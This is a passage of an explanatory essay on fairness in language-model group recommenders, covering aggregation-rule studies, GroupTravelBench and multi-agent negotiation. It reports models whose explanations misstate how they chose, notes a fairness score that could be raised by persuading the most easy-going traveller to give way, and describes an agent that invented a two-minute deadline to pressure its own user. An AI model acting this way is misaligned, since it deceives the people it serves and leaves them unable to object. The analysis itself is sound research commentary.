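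In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (July 2025), Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile tested which strategy a language model's choices resemble when the prompt doesn't name one. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 random ratings from 1,500 groups of four, on a scale from 0 to 100, and asked each model for a ranked list of ten items. They compared each list with the lists that four strategies would produce, using nDCG, where 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the results for groups choosing among 25 items.

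| Model | Average | Most Pleasure | Approval Voting | Least Misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Phi-4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Random list | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Most of the lists were closest to those produced by Average, but Gemma 3's were closest to those produced by Most Pleasure. The strategies often favour the same items, so small differences between columns mean little. But Least Misery was the worst match for every model, including with 50 and 75 items. When given no strategy, these models gave relatively little weight to the lowest rating. How similar the members' tastes were had only a small effect on how closely the lists matched.

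The 2026 models behave differently from these and from one another. The August audit gave each model 1,200 cases in which Average and Least Misery pick different options for two people. Half the cases used made-up ratings and half used real MovieLens ratings. The table shows how often each model recommended the option Average would pick.

| Model | Made-up ratings, no instruction | Made-up ratings, model told to decide | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model told to decide |
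|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

These percentages also show how often the models chose the option with the larger min-max gap. When the two strategies disagree about two people, Least Misery's option has a higher minimum but a lower total, so its maximum must be lower and its gap smaller. With film ratings and no instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the more unequal option in just over half of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about a quarter.

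However, none of the models follows a fixed policy. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 per cent for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The person typing the prompt could therefore rerun it until the answer suits them, and the rest of the group would have no way of knowing.

### When the explanation doesn't match the choice

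The models in the July 2025 study also had to explain their lists in plain language. Phi-4's explanations mentioned averaging the ratings at least 94 per cent of the time, whatever the number of items. Yet its lists matched those produced by Average less closely as the number of items grew, with a score of 0.81 for 75 items. Whether it averaged the ratings incorrectly or did something else, its explanation would mislead the group.

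Gemma 3's explanations are harder to reconcile with its choices. With 25 items, its lists were closest to those of Most Pleasure, but 74 per cent of its explanations mentioned averaging. Llama 3.1 often gave no usable reason. With 25 items, 76 per cent of its explanations cited popularity without defining it, for example by describing the items as well liked by the group. Mistral NeMo mentioned diversity in 64 per cent of its explanations for 75 items, although the items were anonymous and had no genres or descriptions. These percentages are totals for each model, so they don't show how many individual explanations were false.

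A false explanation can keep an overridden member from raising a valid objection. Suppose a model recommends i4 to the three friends, as Most Pleasure might, with the explanation that i4 is the film with the highest average. u2, who would rate i4 only 1.5, may accept that the group preferred it, even though i4 averages 3.5 and i1 averages 4.17. If u2 knew that u3's high score alone had decided the choice, u2 could object to the rule or ask for i1. One of Leventhal's conditions for a fair procedure is that people can correct mistakes, and they can't do that if they are misinformed about which procedure was used.

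The August 2026 audit includes one case in which all three newer models gave reasons that fit their choices, but it does not measure how often this happens. It is safer to have a program choose by a stated rule and use the language model only to put that rule into words.

### Letting the group choose the rule

A model can also ask the people affected to decide. In the August 2026 audit, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus rarely did this unprompted. They recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of the conflicts when the prompt didn't say who should decide how to trade off the two people's preferences. When the user reserved that decision, the models almost never recommended a single option. Instead, they set out which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. If both people had the same favourite, so that there was nothing to trade off, GPT-5.6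 Sol still recommended it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5 per cent of cases and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 83 per cent.

But the question goes to the person typing, who is one of the two people affected. In the earlier case, that person gets 4 from option D and only 1 from option C, so they have a reason to ask for Least Misery. The other person, who would get 9 from C, isn't part of the conversation.

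A group chat would avoid this problem. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (Jannach, Delić and colleagues, 2025) proposes that members talk mainly to one another while a language model helps them decide rather than deciding for them, for example by summarising the discussion or pointing out who hasn't been heard. It argues that a group must find both the process and the result fair and transparent. Such a chat could help members who avoid conflict, like those in the travel experiment by Delic and colleagues, but the paper is an essay and doesn't test this.

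### Planning a trip for several people

In *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models in group chats and reported the min-max ratio, which they call Group Fairness. Their benchmark has 650 travel-planning tasks for groups of two to six, with another language model playing the travellers. Each traveller has a hidden list of preferences, from things they insist on to things they refuse. A traveller's utility is the total of the points a plan gains for satisfying their preferences and loses for violating them, at one or two points per preference.

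The table shows results for the three models that Cheng and colleagues class as frontier (leading) models, and for one small model as a comparison. Mean utility includes a penalty for splitting the group.

| Model | Min-max ratio | Mean utility | Preferences discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.54 | 10.47 | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.52 | 9.66 | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.48 | 7.21 | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking mode) | 0.48 | 5.72 | 22% |

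None of the nine models reached an average ratio of 0.55. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-4B had nearly the same ratio although GPT-5.1's plans were better for the average traveller, so the ratio needs a measure of quality beside it. Some of the inequality may come from poor questioning. The simulated travellers revealed their preferences only when the model addressed them or a plan violated a strong preference, and most models discovered less than a third of what the travellers wanted.

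These ratios have several weaknesses as a measure of fairness. Cheng and colleagues calculate utility after any compromises, so a traveller who agrees to drop a demand no longer loses points when the plan ignores it. A model could therefore raise its fairness score by persuading the most easy-going person to give way. The formula also fails when utilities are negative, as they can be. Two travellers with utilities of −4 and −2 would have a min-max ratio of 2, although a perfectly equal plan scores 1. Finally, at most 12 per cent of any model's plans passed all nine checks on matters such as transport, lodging and scheduling, so most of the ratios describe trips the group could not have taken as planned.

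The results date from May 2026, and OpenAI has since released successors to GPT-5.1, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the August audit. The low ratios therefore describe only those nine models, and newer ones may do better.

### An agent for each member

Another approach uses a separate language model agent to represent each member. Zhou and colleagues' system uses GPT-4o, now an old model, and its agents discuss the choice over several rounds until they agree. The members take no part in the discussion. The leader is someone whose tastes fit the group's usual topics, so an outlier like u3 is unlikely to lead. Zhou and colleagues test how well the system predicts what groups chose, so their results don't show whether the agents' agreements are fair.

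A system that uses agents still needs a rule for combining their outputs. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which each agent pursues one party's goals, and strategies such as those from social choice theory combine the results. They regard the method of combining as fundamental to a fair result. Designers therefore still have to choose between Average and Least Misery, but at a later stage.

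Agents can also negotiate directly. In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) built an exchange through which many people's personal agents send one another structured messages. Stricter policies made the exchanges fairer and more robust, but also slower, and required more messages. A few extra seconds would hardly matter to friends choosing a film.

A harder question is how much control members should keep over their agents. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares three kinds of AI help for people bargaining over resources: an adviser, a coach, and a delegate that acts for the user without asking for approval at each step. People preferred the adviser but achieved the highest welfare with the delegate. With an adviser or coach, they often changed or ignored good proposals. Higher welfare doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between members. The studies of Spliddit also suggest that people may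 accept a worse result more readily if they had a say in it.

Asking for a member's consent is also a weak safeguard if the agent controls what that member hears. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes a negotiation in which an agent pressed its own user to accept a deal. The agent invented a two-minute deadline and said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected in time. A record of that negotiation could show that both people agreed, even though one had agreed under a false deadline.
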